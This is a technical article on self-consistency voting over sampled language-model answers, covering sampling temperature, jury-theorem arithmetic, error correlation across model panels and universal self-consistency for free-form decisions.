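# Self-consistency voting over the sampled decisions of language models

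## How voting over sampled answers works

Self-consistency means asking a language model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* for arithmetic and commonsense questions, where it raised accuracy considerably without extra training. Developers and researchers also use it for decisions, such as a choice between options, a value judgment, or the next action of an agent (a program that lets a language model run commands, click links or send messages, and then feeds the results back to it). Unlike arithmetic problems, decisions often have no answer key to check against, which affects almost every step of the method.

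### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" might have a probability of 0.92. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "Paris" about 92 times out of 100. A complete answer produced by sampling is called a sample, and two samples for the same prompt can reach different conclusions.

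The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model's raw output is a score for each token, and the probabilities follow from the scores:

P(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

A temperature (T) below 1 widens the gaps in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, the split becomes 69 to 31 at T = 0.5 and 55 to 45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the most likely token takes all the probability, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. Many systems also restrict sampling to the k most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

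One different token often changes the rest of the text, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. At each token of an answer, they swapped in each probable alternative, let the model finish the text many times from that point, and tallied the final answers. At some tokens the tally changed abruptly. Their illustration is a question about the current British head of state, where the model answers Queen Elizabeth if its reasoning begins by putting the year at 2021, and King Charles if it begins with 2024. Some of the forks they found were at less obvious places, including punctuation marks. When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so most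 of the variation between samples comes from the reasoning.

Even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, engineers requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the completions matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs varied because the server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Once the engineers removed the dependence on the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. The differences in this test were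 only in wording, but a near-tie early in a chain of reasoning could lead to a different decision.

Users cannot always set the temperature, either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Anyone voting over samples from such a model has to accept the level of randomness the provider has chosen.

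### From samples to a vote

The procedure in Wang and colleagues has five steps.

1. Write a prompt that makes the model reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked examples in front of the question.
2. Sample m responses to this one prompt, each with its own reasoning.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and set the reasoning aside. In 2022 a short program did this by reading whatever followed the words "The answer is".
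4. Count how many responses gave each answer.
5. Return the answer with the highest count.

In symbols, if a₁, …, aₘ are the extracted answers, the method returns

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 𝟙(aᵢ = a)

where 𝟙 is 1 if the i-th answer equals a and 0 if it does not. Papers usually call this majority voting. Strictly it is a plurality vote, since the winner needs more votes than any other answer and may well have less than half of them. The fraction of samples behind the winner is its vote share, and the number of votes by which it leads the runner-up is the margin.

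Wang and colleagues describe what happens to the reasoning as "marginalizing out". The phrase comes from probability theory, where it means adding up over all the values of a variable that one does not care about. Here that variable is the reasoning path r. The probability that the model gives answer a, by whatever route, is

P(a | prompt) = Σᵣ P(r, a | prompt)

There are far too many possible reasoning paths to compute this sum directly, but sampling can estimate it. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimator (an estimate from random draws) of the model's distribution over answers. With more samples, the vote shares approach the true probabilities, and the winner becomes more likely to be the modal answer, the final answer the model gives with the highest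 probability under that prompt and those settings.

The modal answer and the greedy answer can differ. Suppose a company has a model decide on refund requests, and for one request the model has four possible lines of reasoning, each starting with a different token. One has a probability of 0.4 and ends in "refuse". The other three have a probability of 0.2 each and all end in "approve". Greedy decoding picks the first token with probability 0.4 and arrives at "refuse". But "approve" has a total probability of 0.6, so it is the modal answer, and a vote over enough samples will return it. If the three "approve" paths shared their first token, that token would have a probability of 0.6 and greedy decoding would pick it instead. With only five samples, "refuse" still wins the vote about 32% of the time.

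In the same example, the modal answer depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives more weight to the path that leads to "refuse", and the probability of that answer rises from 40% to 57%. The modal answer switches to "refuse" at a temperature of about 0.63, and below that, taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to return "refuse". Li and colleagues point out that, in general, temperature changes both the distribution that the vote estimates and the noise in the estimate. On two sets of mathematics problems, they found that single samples became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the vote, given enough samples, became more accurate, often peaking near 1.0. With few samples a lower temperature did better, because votes at a high temperature are more scattered and need more samples to settle. A developer can pick the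 temperature that scores best on a mathematics test, but it isn't clear how to choose one for a refund decision that has no known right answer.

The greedy answer sometimes differs from the most common sampled answer. In one question that Bigelow and colleagues analysed, the greedy text ended with the wrong answer, the actress Mia Sara. When they restarted the model from early points in that text, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. This remained true until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. It answered yes under greedy decoding, but two sampled responses compared the city with Albany, New York and answered no. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the population figures in those responses were slightly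 wrong. The vote still includes both "no" answers because it counts only final answers, giving them equal weight whether or not the reasoning is sound.

### What the 2022 experiment found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four language models: UL2, with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), LaMDA, with 137 billion, GPT-3, with 175 billion and in two versions, and PaLM, with 540 billion. They drew 40 samples for each question and took the vote, then repeated this 10 times and averaged the results. The temperature was 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA and 0.7 for GPT-3 and PaLM. They compared the results with greedy decoding, using the same worked examples in the prompt.

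Three of their test sets are GSM8K, which has grade-school math problems with numerical answers; CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge; and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy on each in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with the vote.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
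|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 51.4 → 55.7 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 → 27.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 → 23.4 | 46.6 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 61.7 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 → 74.4 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 75.3 → 81.6 |

For PaLM-540B, the vote added almost 18 points on GSM8K, 6.3 on StrategyQA and only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. Part of the difference is that the model had more errors to fix in mathematics. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, suggests correcting for this by dividing the gain by the share of questions the model got wrong without voting. A clear gap remains when this correction is applied to the 2022 figures, with the vote removing about 41% of PaLM's errors on GSM8K, 26% on StrategyQA and 8% on CommonsenseQA. The stronger version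 of GPT-3 shows the same order, but the weaker models do not, and UL2 did better on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K by this measure. The results therefore support only the claim that, for the two strongest models of 2022, voting repaired a far larger share of mistakes in arithmetic than in choices between given options. A likely reason is that wrong numbers can scatter over many values, whereas all wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same word.

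The gain from voting also depended on how the answers were varied. With LaMDA on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times, decoded greedily each time and voted over the results, which raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 samples from one unshuffled prompt raised it to 27.7%. Beam search, a decoding method that extends several high-probability texts at once, also did worse than random sampling, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its texts being too similar.

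Wang and colleagues then tested whether some votes should count for more than others. They tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole response. Because this is a product of many numbers below 1, long responses get tiny weights, so they also tried a version normalized for length (the geometric mean of the token probabilities). With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, accuracy was 74.4% with the plain count, 74.1% with the normalized weights, and 59.9% with the raw probabilities. On CommonsenseQA, the plain count and the normalized weights both gave 80.7%. The normalized weights made almost no difference because the model gave similar normalized probabilities to all responses, right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the normalized weights for each answer, which removes the effect of how often the answer occurred, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 22.1%, so nearly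 all the useful information was in the count.

A later study supports the finding that weighting each answer by the model's confidence works about as well as a plain vote, which counts every answer equally. Althoubi tested seven confidence-weighted methods on eight newer models and five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set significantly beat the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

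The gains from voting have shrunk since 2022, at least on tests of that kind. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 99.6% with 15 samples. For a smaller Gemini model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 20 samples added 0.4%. This was a small study by one person, and it isn't a clean replication because a second model picked the most consistent answer, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how often each answer appeared. Even so, when a model already answers almost every question correctly, voting has little room to improve its score.

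### What changes when the output is a decision

Wang and colleagues note that their method applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, because counting votes requires knowing whether two answers are the same. They add that it could extend to open text if someone found a good measure of whether two responses agree. "Approve" and "refuse" meet the condition. A plan, a reply to a customer or a command typed into a terminal may not, since two commands can differ in every character and do the same thing. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists reliable matching of answers as a condition for voting to be attractive, and it mentions sparse agreement as a difficulty in long agent tasks. Universal self-consistency avoids the matching problem by having the model itself pick the most consistent of its sampled answers.

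The argument for voting in 2022 was that many lines of reasoning can lead to a hard problem's one correct answer, while mistakes lead to different answers, so agreement is evidence of correctness. This argument doesn't apply to decisions with no single correct answer, such as whether a hospital should favour younger patients. The vote still estimates which answer the model is most likely to give under a given prompt, but it doesn't show whether that answer is good. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA provide little evidence about such decisions because their questions, though framed as choices, have answer keys.

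Sometimes several actions are equally good. An agent that has to free up disk space might sensibly list the largest files, check which folders are temporary, or ask the user. Suppose each of these gets 20% of the samples and deleting a folder immediately gets 40%. Deletion wins the plurality vote, although 60% of the samples chose a more careful step. The careful actions split the vote because they have separate labels, whereas the three lines of reasoning in the refund example shared one label and were counted together. If the developer had grouped the careful actions under "look before deleting", that label would have won with 60%. In mathematics, 18 and 18.0 are plainly the same answer, but with actions somebody has to decide how finely to divide them, and that choice can change which action wins.

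Some mistakes are also worse than others. Returning the most probable answer minimizes the expected number of mistakes, which is the right aim if all mistakes are equally bad, as on a test. Suppose the vote is 70 to 30 for approving a payment, and assume, generously, that these shares are the true probabilities that the payment is legitimate or fraudulent. If paying a fraudster costs ten times as much as delaying an honest customer, approval has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and refusal one of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Majority voting would approve the payment even though refusing it has a much lower expected cost. The vote reflects these costs only as far as the model's reasoning in each sample took them into account. A developer can correct for this by requiring a larger share of the votes for the riskier option, but must first decide what each mistake costs and how far to trust the vote shares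 as probabilities.

Finally, an action changes the situation. Sampling forty answers to an arithmetic problem doesn't change the problem, but once an agent has sent an email or overwritten a file, the next vote has to start from the result, even if the action was a mistake. Errors can therefore build up over a task in a way that they don't in a list of separate questions. If each vote picked a sound action 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no mistake could be undone, an agent would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

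## When more votes help and when they confirm an error

A vote's accuracy depends on how often a single sample is correct. Taking more samples makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to win, so repeated votes are also more likely to agree, but the result is correct only if that answer is correct. Sometimes a model makes a systematic error, giving one wrong answer more often than the right one, and then more samples make the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

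### Two options

The arithmetic comes from a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists its assumptions. Every voter picks one of two options. All voters have the same probability of being right, which is above one half. They vote independently, without influencing each other or following the same outside influence. Under these conditions, if the number of voters is odd, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

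In self-consistency the voters are samples, and p is the probability that a single sample gives the right answer to a particular question. With an odd number m of samples, the vote is right with probability

P(m) = Σₖ C(m, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where k runs over all whole numbers above m/2, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of m. For three samples at p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which adds up to 64.8%. The table gives the accuracy of the vote in percent for other values.

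| One sample | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | 41 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35.2 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 9.7 |
| 45 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| 55 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 63.3 | 74.1 |
| 60 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 75.3 | 90.3 |
| 70 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 99.6 |

The rows for 40% and 60% mirror each other because a model that is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time. At either accuracy, two single samples agree 52% of the time, and two separate 41-sample votes agree about 83% of the time. If a developer reruns the vote and gets the same answer, it is probably the model's most common answer, but it may still be wrong.

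Voting needs many samples when p is close to one half. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, uses a standard inequality to show that, for p above one half, the majority of m samples is wrong with probability at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²). By this limit, about 230 samples are enough to bring the error below 1% at p = 0.6, and about 920 are enough at p = 0.55, since halving the distance from one half quadruples the number the limit requires.

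### Winning with less than half of the samples

When there are more than two options, the right answer can win even if p is below one half. Karge describes a version of the jury theorem for any number of options, in which the right answer only has to be more probable than each rival. For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. With ties settled at random, a vote over three samples is right 48% of the time and a vote over five is right 65%. If the wrong samples all gave the same answer instead, a vote over five would be right only 32% of the time.

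Voting benefits less from scatter in decisions with a short list of options than in arithmetic, because the wrong samples may concentrate on one option. Scatter can also hurt the better choice, as it did in the disk-space example.

### Easy and hard questions

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if the vote would be right with infinitely many samples, and hard if it would be wrong. To tell which it is, they subtract the probability of the right answer y from that of the most common wrong answer:

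d = maxₐ≠ᵧ P(a) − P(y)

The question is hard if d is positive and easy if d is negative. The sign of d depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, and has little to do with how difficult people find the question.

Chen and colleagues tested how the number of samples affects GPT-3.5's accuracy on four multiple-choice sets, averaging their results over 1,000 runs. The set closest to a decision task was AVeriTeC, in which the model labeled each of 500 claims "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". As the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell, because it rose on the easy claims and fell on the hard ones. On one easy claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict in 67% of samples. On one hard claim, it gave the right verdict in 34% and a particular wrong verdict in 56%, so a large vote on that claim was always wrong.

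In another variant tested, the model first discards answers it judges wrong and then votes on the rest. This variant followed the same pattern on AVeriTeC. On a set of high-school physics questions, however, the plain vote's performance rose and then fell, while the filtered vote's performance fell and then rose.

#### What two more votes add

The two-option case, where q = 1 − p, shows where these curves come from. After 2j − 1 votes, two more votes can change the winner only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other.

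- The right answer leads by one vote with probability C(2j−1, j) · pʲ · qʲ⁻¹. Both new votes are then wrong with probability q², and the right answer loses its lead.
- The wrong answer leads by one vote with probability C(2j−1, j) · pʲ⁻¹ · qʲ. Both new votes are then right with probability p², and the right answer takes the lead.

Multiplying out each case and subtracting the first from the second gives the change in accuracy:

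P(2j+1) − P(2j−1) = (2p − 1) · C(2j−1, j) · (pq)ʲ

Chen and colleagues prove the same result in a different notation. At p = 0.6, going from one vote to three adds 0.2 × 1 × 0.24, or 4.8 percentage points, and going from three to five adds 3.5 points. Each additional pair of votes helps on easy questions, where 2p − 1 is positive, and hurts on hard ones, where it is negative. The changes get smaller with each pair and shrink fastest when p is far from one half, because pq is then small.

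Adding votes can therefore raise accuracy on a mixed set of questions at first and lower it later. In this example, 70% of the questions have p = 0.85 and the other 30% have p = 0.45. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Votes | Questions with p = 0.85 | Questions with p = 0.45 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 45 | 73 |
| 3 | 94 | 43 | 79 |
| 5 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| 9 | 99 | 38 | 81 |
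| 41 | 100 | 26 | 78 |
| 101 | 100 | 16 | 75 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 70 |

With nine votes, accuracy on the easy questions has almost stopped rising, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling slowly over hundreds of votes. Beyond about 160 votes, voting is less accurate overall than taking a single sample.

#### The best number of votes

The same formula gives a general rule. Let α be the share of easy questions, all with probability p₁, and let the remaining questions have probability p₂. Adding two votes after 2j − 1 raises overall accuracy exactly when

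α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁q₁)ʲ > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂q₂)ʲ

If p₁ + p₂ is above 1, as in the example, the easy questions are further from one half than the hard ones and the left side shrinks faster. Accuracy then either rises and later falls, or falls from the start. If p₁ + p₂ is below 1, the right side shrinks faster, and accuracy either rises throughout or falls and later rises. In both cases the first extra pair of votes helps if α is above 1 − 1/t, where

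t = 1 + p₂q₂(½ − p₂) / (p₁q₁(p₁ − ½))

Chen and colleagues give different conditions in Theorem 2 of the June 2024 version of their paper. Under that theorem, accuracy always rises with more votes if p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and α is at least 1 − 1/t. The example above is a counterexample, because accuracy drops from 81% to 70% even though p₁ + p₂ is 1.3 and α is 0.7, well above the threshold of 0.22. The proof relies on p₁q₁/(p₂q₂) being greater than 1 when p₁ + p₂ is above 1, but the ratio is then less than 1.

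The paper's own simulations agree with the corrected rule. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.1, accuracy in those simulations rises steadily when 60% of the questions are easy, but falls before it rises when 40% are easy. The corrected rule puts the boundary between these two patterns at 45%.

Where accuracy rises and then falls, setting the two sides of the inequality equal and solving for j gives the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for the best number of samples:

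m* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂q₂ / (p₁q₁)]

In the example, m* is 8.4, so the best choice is nine, the nearest odd number. Real question sets have more than two levels of difficulty, so Chen and colleagues fit a curve to the accuracy measured at a few sample sizes and use it to predict accuracy at others. On AVeriTeC, they fitted the curve at six sizes between 2 and 100, and its predictions for other sizes were close to the measured results.

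Even with the known answers that this requires, the best number of votes for a whole set is a compromise, because more votes help on easy questions but a single sample is better on hard ones. In a set with many hard questions, even the first extra votes can lower accuracy, as happened with the small models in a study covered in the section on costs.

### What a margin is worth

A developer who sees eight samples for one option and six for the other may want to know how far to trust the winner. For two options, the answer depends on the margin and not on the total number of votes. Suppose that both options are equally likely to be right before the vote, and that a of the samples chose option A and b chose option B. If A is right, this result has a probability proportional to pᵃqᵇ. If B is right, it is proportional to pᵇqᵃ. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/q)ᵃ⁻ᵇ, in which all the votes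 that cancel out have disappeared. With a margin of d = a − b, the probability that the leading option is right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

At p = 0.7, the majority answer has an 84.5% chance of being right after an 8 to 6 split. The chance is the same after 2 to 0 or 101 to 99, because it depends only on the margin. A margin of three raises it to 92.7% and a margin of five to 98.6%. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a majority of 14 voters at p = 0.7 is right 93.8% of the time on average. The chance after an 8 to 6 split is lower than that average, so someone who becomes less confident after seeing the split is reacting correctly.

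The formula only works if p is known for the individual question, and an average over many questions is a poor substitute. In the mixed set above, the average p is 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the majority is right in a 5 to 4 split. The true figure is 51%, because most such splits come from the hard questions. The formula also overstates the reliability of unanimous votes. It implies that a 9 to 0 result is wrong about once in 7,700 cases, but in this set it is wrong about once in 120.

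A developer can't tell from the votes whether p is above or below one half. As Sasahara and colleagues note, p = 0.7 and p = 0.3 produce the same splits equally often. The leader of an 8 to 6 vote is right 84.5% of the time when p = 0.7 and 15.5% of the time when p = 0.3. To know which case applies, the developer needs outside evidence, such as the model's record on similar decisions that people have checked.

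Some disagreement is normal even when the vote is very reliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 samples, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet about 61% of votes have at least two samples on each side. A rule that sent every such split to a human reviewer would mostly send correct answers.

### Independent samples and shared mistakes

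Sasahara and colleagues emphasize that repeated samples from one model are independent draws if the model, prompt and settings stay the same, even on questions where p is below one half. The jury theorem fails on those questions because each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. Researchers often explain the limits of voting by "correlated errors", a phrase that is easy to misread as meaning that one sample affects the next.

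Correlation appears only when someone pools the results of many questions without knowing which are hard. If the first sample on an unknown question is wrong, the question is probably a hard one, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong as well. Aksu treats the general case, in which voters are independent once some shared factor is fixed. Here the shared factor is the question. If p̄ is the average of p over all questions, the correlation between two samples on the same question is

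γ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Aksu derives two results from this setup. The first is an error floor. If no question has p exactly one half, the share of wrong outcomes approaches the share of questions with p below one half as the number of votes grows.

The second result is an effective number of votes. The vote share over m correlated votes varies as much as it would over

m_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)γ)

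independent votes, and this number can never exceed 1/γ. In the mixed set above, γ is 0.17, so even a thousand samples per question are worth fewer than six independent votes in this sense. The error floor is 30%, the share of hard questions.

The effective number of votes doesn't determine the vote's accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which half of the questions have p = 0.51 and half have p = 0.89. Its γ is also about 0.17, and 1/γ is again just under six. But every p is above 0.5, so the error floor is zero and voting eventually gets every question right, though a question with p = 0.51 needs about 6,800 samples before the vote is right 95% of the time. With 14 samples, the vote is right on 76% of the questions, compared with 94% if every question had the average p of 0.7.

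The useful figure for a developer is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Average accuracy and correlation are not enough to calculate it. The same applies to agents, which can make systematic errors over whole runs.

### Panels of different models

Drawing more samples from one model does not change p on any question. Adding other models may help, because a question that is hard for one may be easy for another. How much it helps depends on how often the models fail on the same questions, which two studies from 2026 measured.

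In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer. Each model ran at temperature zero and voted once on each pair.

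The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.391. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same error patterns who voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the real judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

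The effective number of votes stayed near two in Kohli's other tests. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar sets of sentences, where the panel trailed its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first lowered the number to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on the first set from 72.0% to only 72.2%.

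Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided, and for those the most common label is a weak standard of truth. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli attributes just 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% to some pairs being harder than others, but this estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, sorting the pairs into three groups. If most models get a pair wrong that people find obvious, the estimate therefore treats the shared error as dependence between judges, although the pair may simply be hard for models.

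An older model of dependence gives an idea of how much a correlation of this size can matter. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decides alone. Karge shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π², so a correlation of 0.391 would mean copying the leader 63% of the time. With two options and p = 0.7, a very large panel finds the right answer if π is below 0.29, a correlation of only 0.08. Above that, most voters are wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so the panel is right 70% of the time, the same as one voter. Real judges don't follow a leader, and Kohli's panel did beat its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time, but the gain was small for nine times as many calls.

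In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied decisions to approve or reject. They gave 28 models 1,557 items from four areas: claims to check against evidence, solutions to math problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Every item had a known right decision. Each model voted on each item once at temperature zero and three times at temperature 0.7, which gave 174,384 votes.

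Li and Hai describe the dependence between judges with a latent correlation, ρ. They assume that each judge has a hidden continuous score and approves when that score falls on one side of a cutoff, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. This is close to Kohli's result, because for judges as accurate as those in Kohli's panel, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.4.

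For repeated samples from the same model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples hardly reduced the loss. The samples for any given item were still independent draws, but a correlation this high across items means that p was close to 0 or 1 on most of them. The model therefore nearly always repeated its own decision, and voting rarely changed it. By this measure, adding a different model helped more than sampling the same one again.

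The error floor for a panel of equally accurate judges with two options, in the model that Li and Hai use, is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is the accuracy of one judge, which must be above one half. For judges who are right 80% of the time with ρ = 0.6, the floor is about 14%. An unlimited number of such judges would remove less than a third of the errors that one of them makes. Latent correlations between families varied widely, however. Over the middle 90% of the estimates, the share of one judge's errors that would remain ranges from 21% to 90%. A developer who can measure correlations on labelled cases may therefore be able to find models that complement each other well.

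Li and Hai also tested whether a majority is the right threshold when false approvals and false rejections are not equally serious. They used half of the items to choose how many approvals a committee should require and the other half to measure the resulting loss. They tested committees of three to nine votes and five weightings, from false approvals mattering a quarter as much as false rejections to four times as much. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 with majority voting, 52.50 when they chose the threshold to suit the weighting but assumed independent errors, and 50.77 when they also took the measured correlations into account. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the threshold to the weighting, which a developer can do without knowing how the judges' errors are correlated.

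## Choosing among free-form answers that cannot be counted

A model giving free-form advice rarely writes the same text twice. Two responses can make the same recommendation in different words, or recommend the same choice with different conditions. A program that counts only identical texts as agreement then gives each response one vote, and none wins.

In universal self-consistency, a model selects the response and no votes are counted. Other methods define when two responses are the same, or how similar they are, and a program then finds the largest group or the most typical response. With both approaches, the response selected can depend on which differences are treated as important, as in the disk-space example.

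### One question, six pieces of advice

Suppose someone asks a model six times whether to accept a job offer and gets these answers.

| Sample | Advice | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the job if they raise the salary by 10%. | accept | higher salary |
| 2 | Say yes, provided you can work from home. | accept | remote work |
| 3 | Accept, as long as you can start in the autumn. | accept | later start |
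| 4 | Accept the offer. | accept | none |
| 5 | Turn it down. | decline | none |
| 6 | I would stay in your current job. | decline | none |

Grouping the six answers by verdict makes "accept" the winner by four votes to two. Grouping them by verdict and conditions puts each accepting answer in its own group, so "decline" wins with two votes. Grouping them by what the person should do next puts the first three answers together as "negotiate", which wins with three votes.

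None of these groupings is wrong in general, but which one is useful depends on facts that the votes don't contain. If the employer agrees to all three conditions, four of the six samples recommend taking the job. If the employer refuses them all, the first three answers become advice to decline, and the count is five to one against. A developer can avoid part of the problem by finding out beforehand which conditions hold and putting them in the prompt, so that the model can give a plain verdict.

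### Universal self-consistency

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues at Google (2023) had the model that wrote the responses compare them. The method has four steps.

1. Sample several responses to the same prompt.
2. Put the question and all the responses, each with a number, into one new prompt.
3. Ask the model to select the most consistent response "based on majority consensus".
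4. Return the selected response whole, with its reasoning and wording.

The prompt doesn't define consistency, so the model can apply a different standard to each task. In one of the paper's examples, each response to a question gave a different list of names. The model picked the list whose entries appeared most often in the other responses.

A response returned whole may include details that most of the other samples lack. In the job example, a model that chooses by verdict may return the first answer, which tells the user that the salary has to rise by 10%, even though only one sample in six mentioned the salary.

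Chen and colleagues tested the method with eight samples per question on PaLM 2-L and gpt-3.5-turbo, both long since superseded. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH (competition problems), BIRD-SQL (database queries), and ARCADE (short Python programs for data analysis). They also used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions and that the model answers in free text. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct, or truthful for TruthfulQA. For the two programming sets, "counting" means running the programs and counting their outputs. The last column shows how often at least one of the eight samples was right.

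| Task and model | Greedy | Random sample | Counting | Universal self-consistency | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.4 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 77.8 | – |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| MATH, gpt-3.5-turbo | 33.2 | 26.3 | 38.0 | 38.1 | – |
| BIRD-SQL, gpt-3.5-turbo | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
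| ARCADE, gpt-3.5-turbo | 26.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 or 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |
| TruthfulQA, gpt-3.5-turbo | 79.8 | 80.6 | – | 82.5 | 94.9 |

Universal self-consistency scored within a percentage point of counting where counting was possible. On ARCADE, counting scored 29.8% when outputs were compared strictly and 30.3% when some small differences were ignored.

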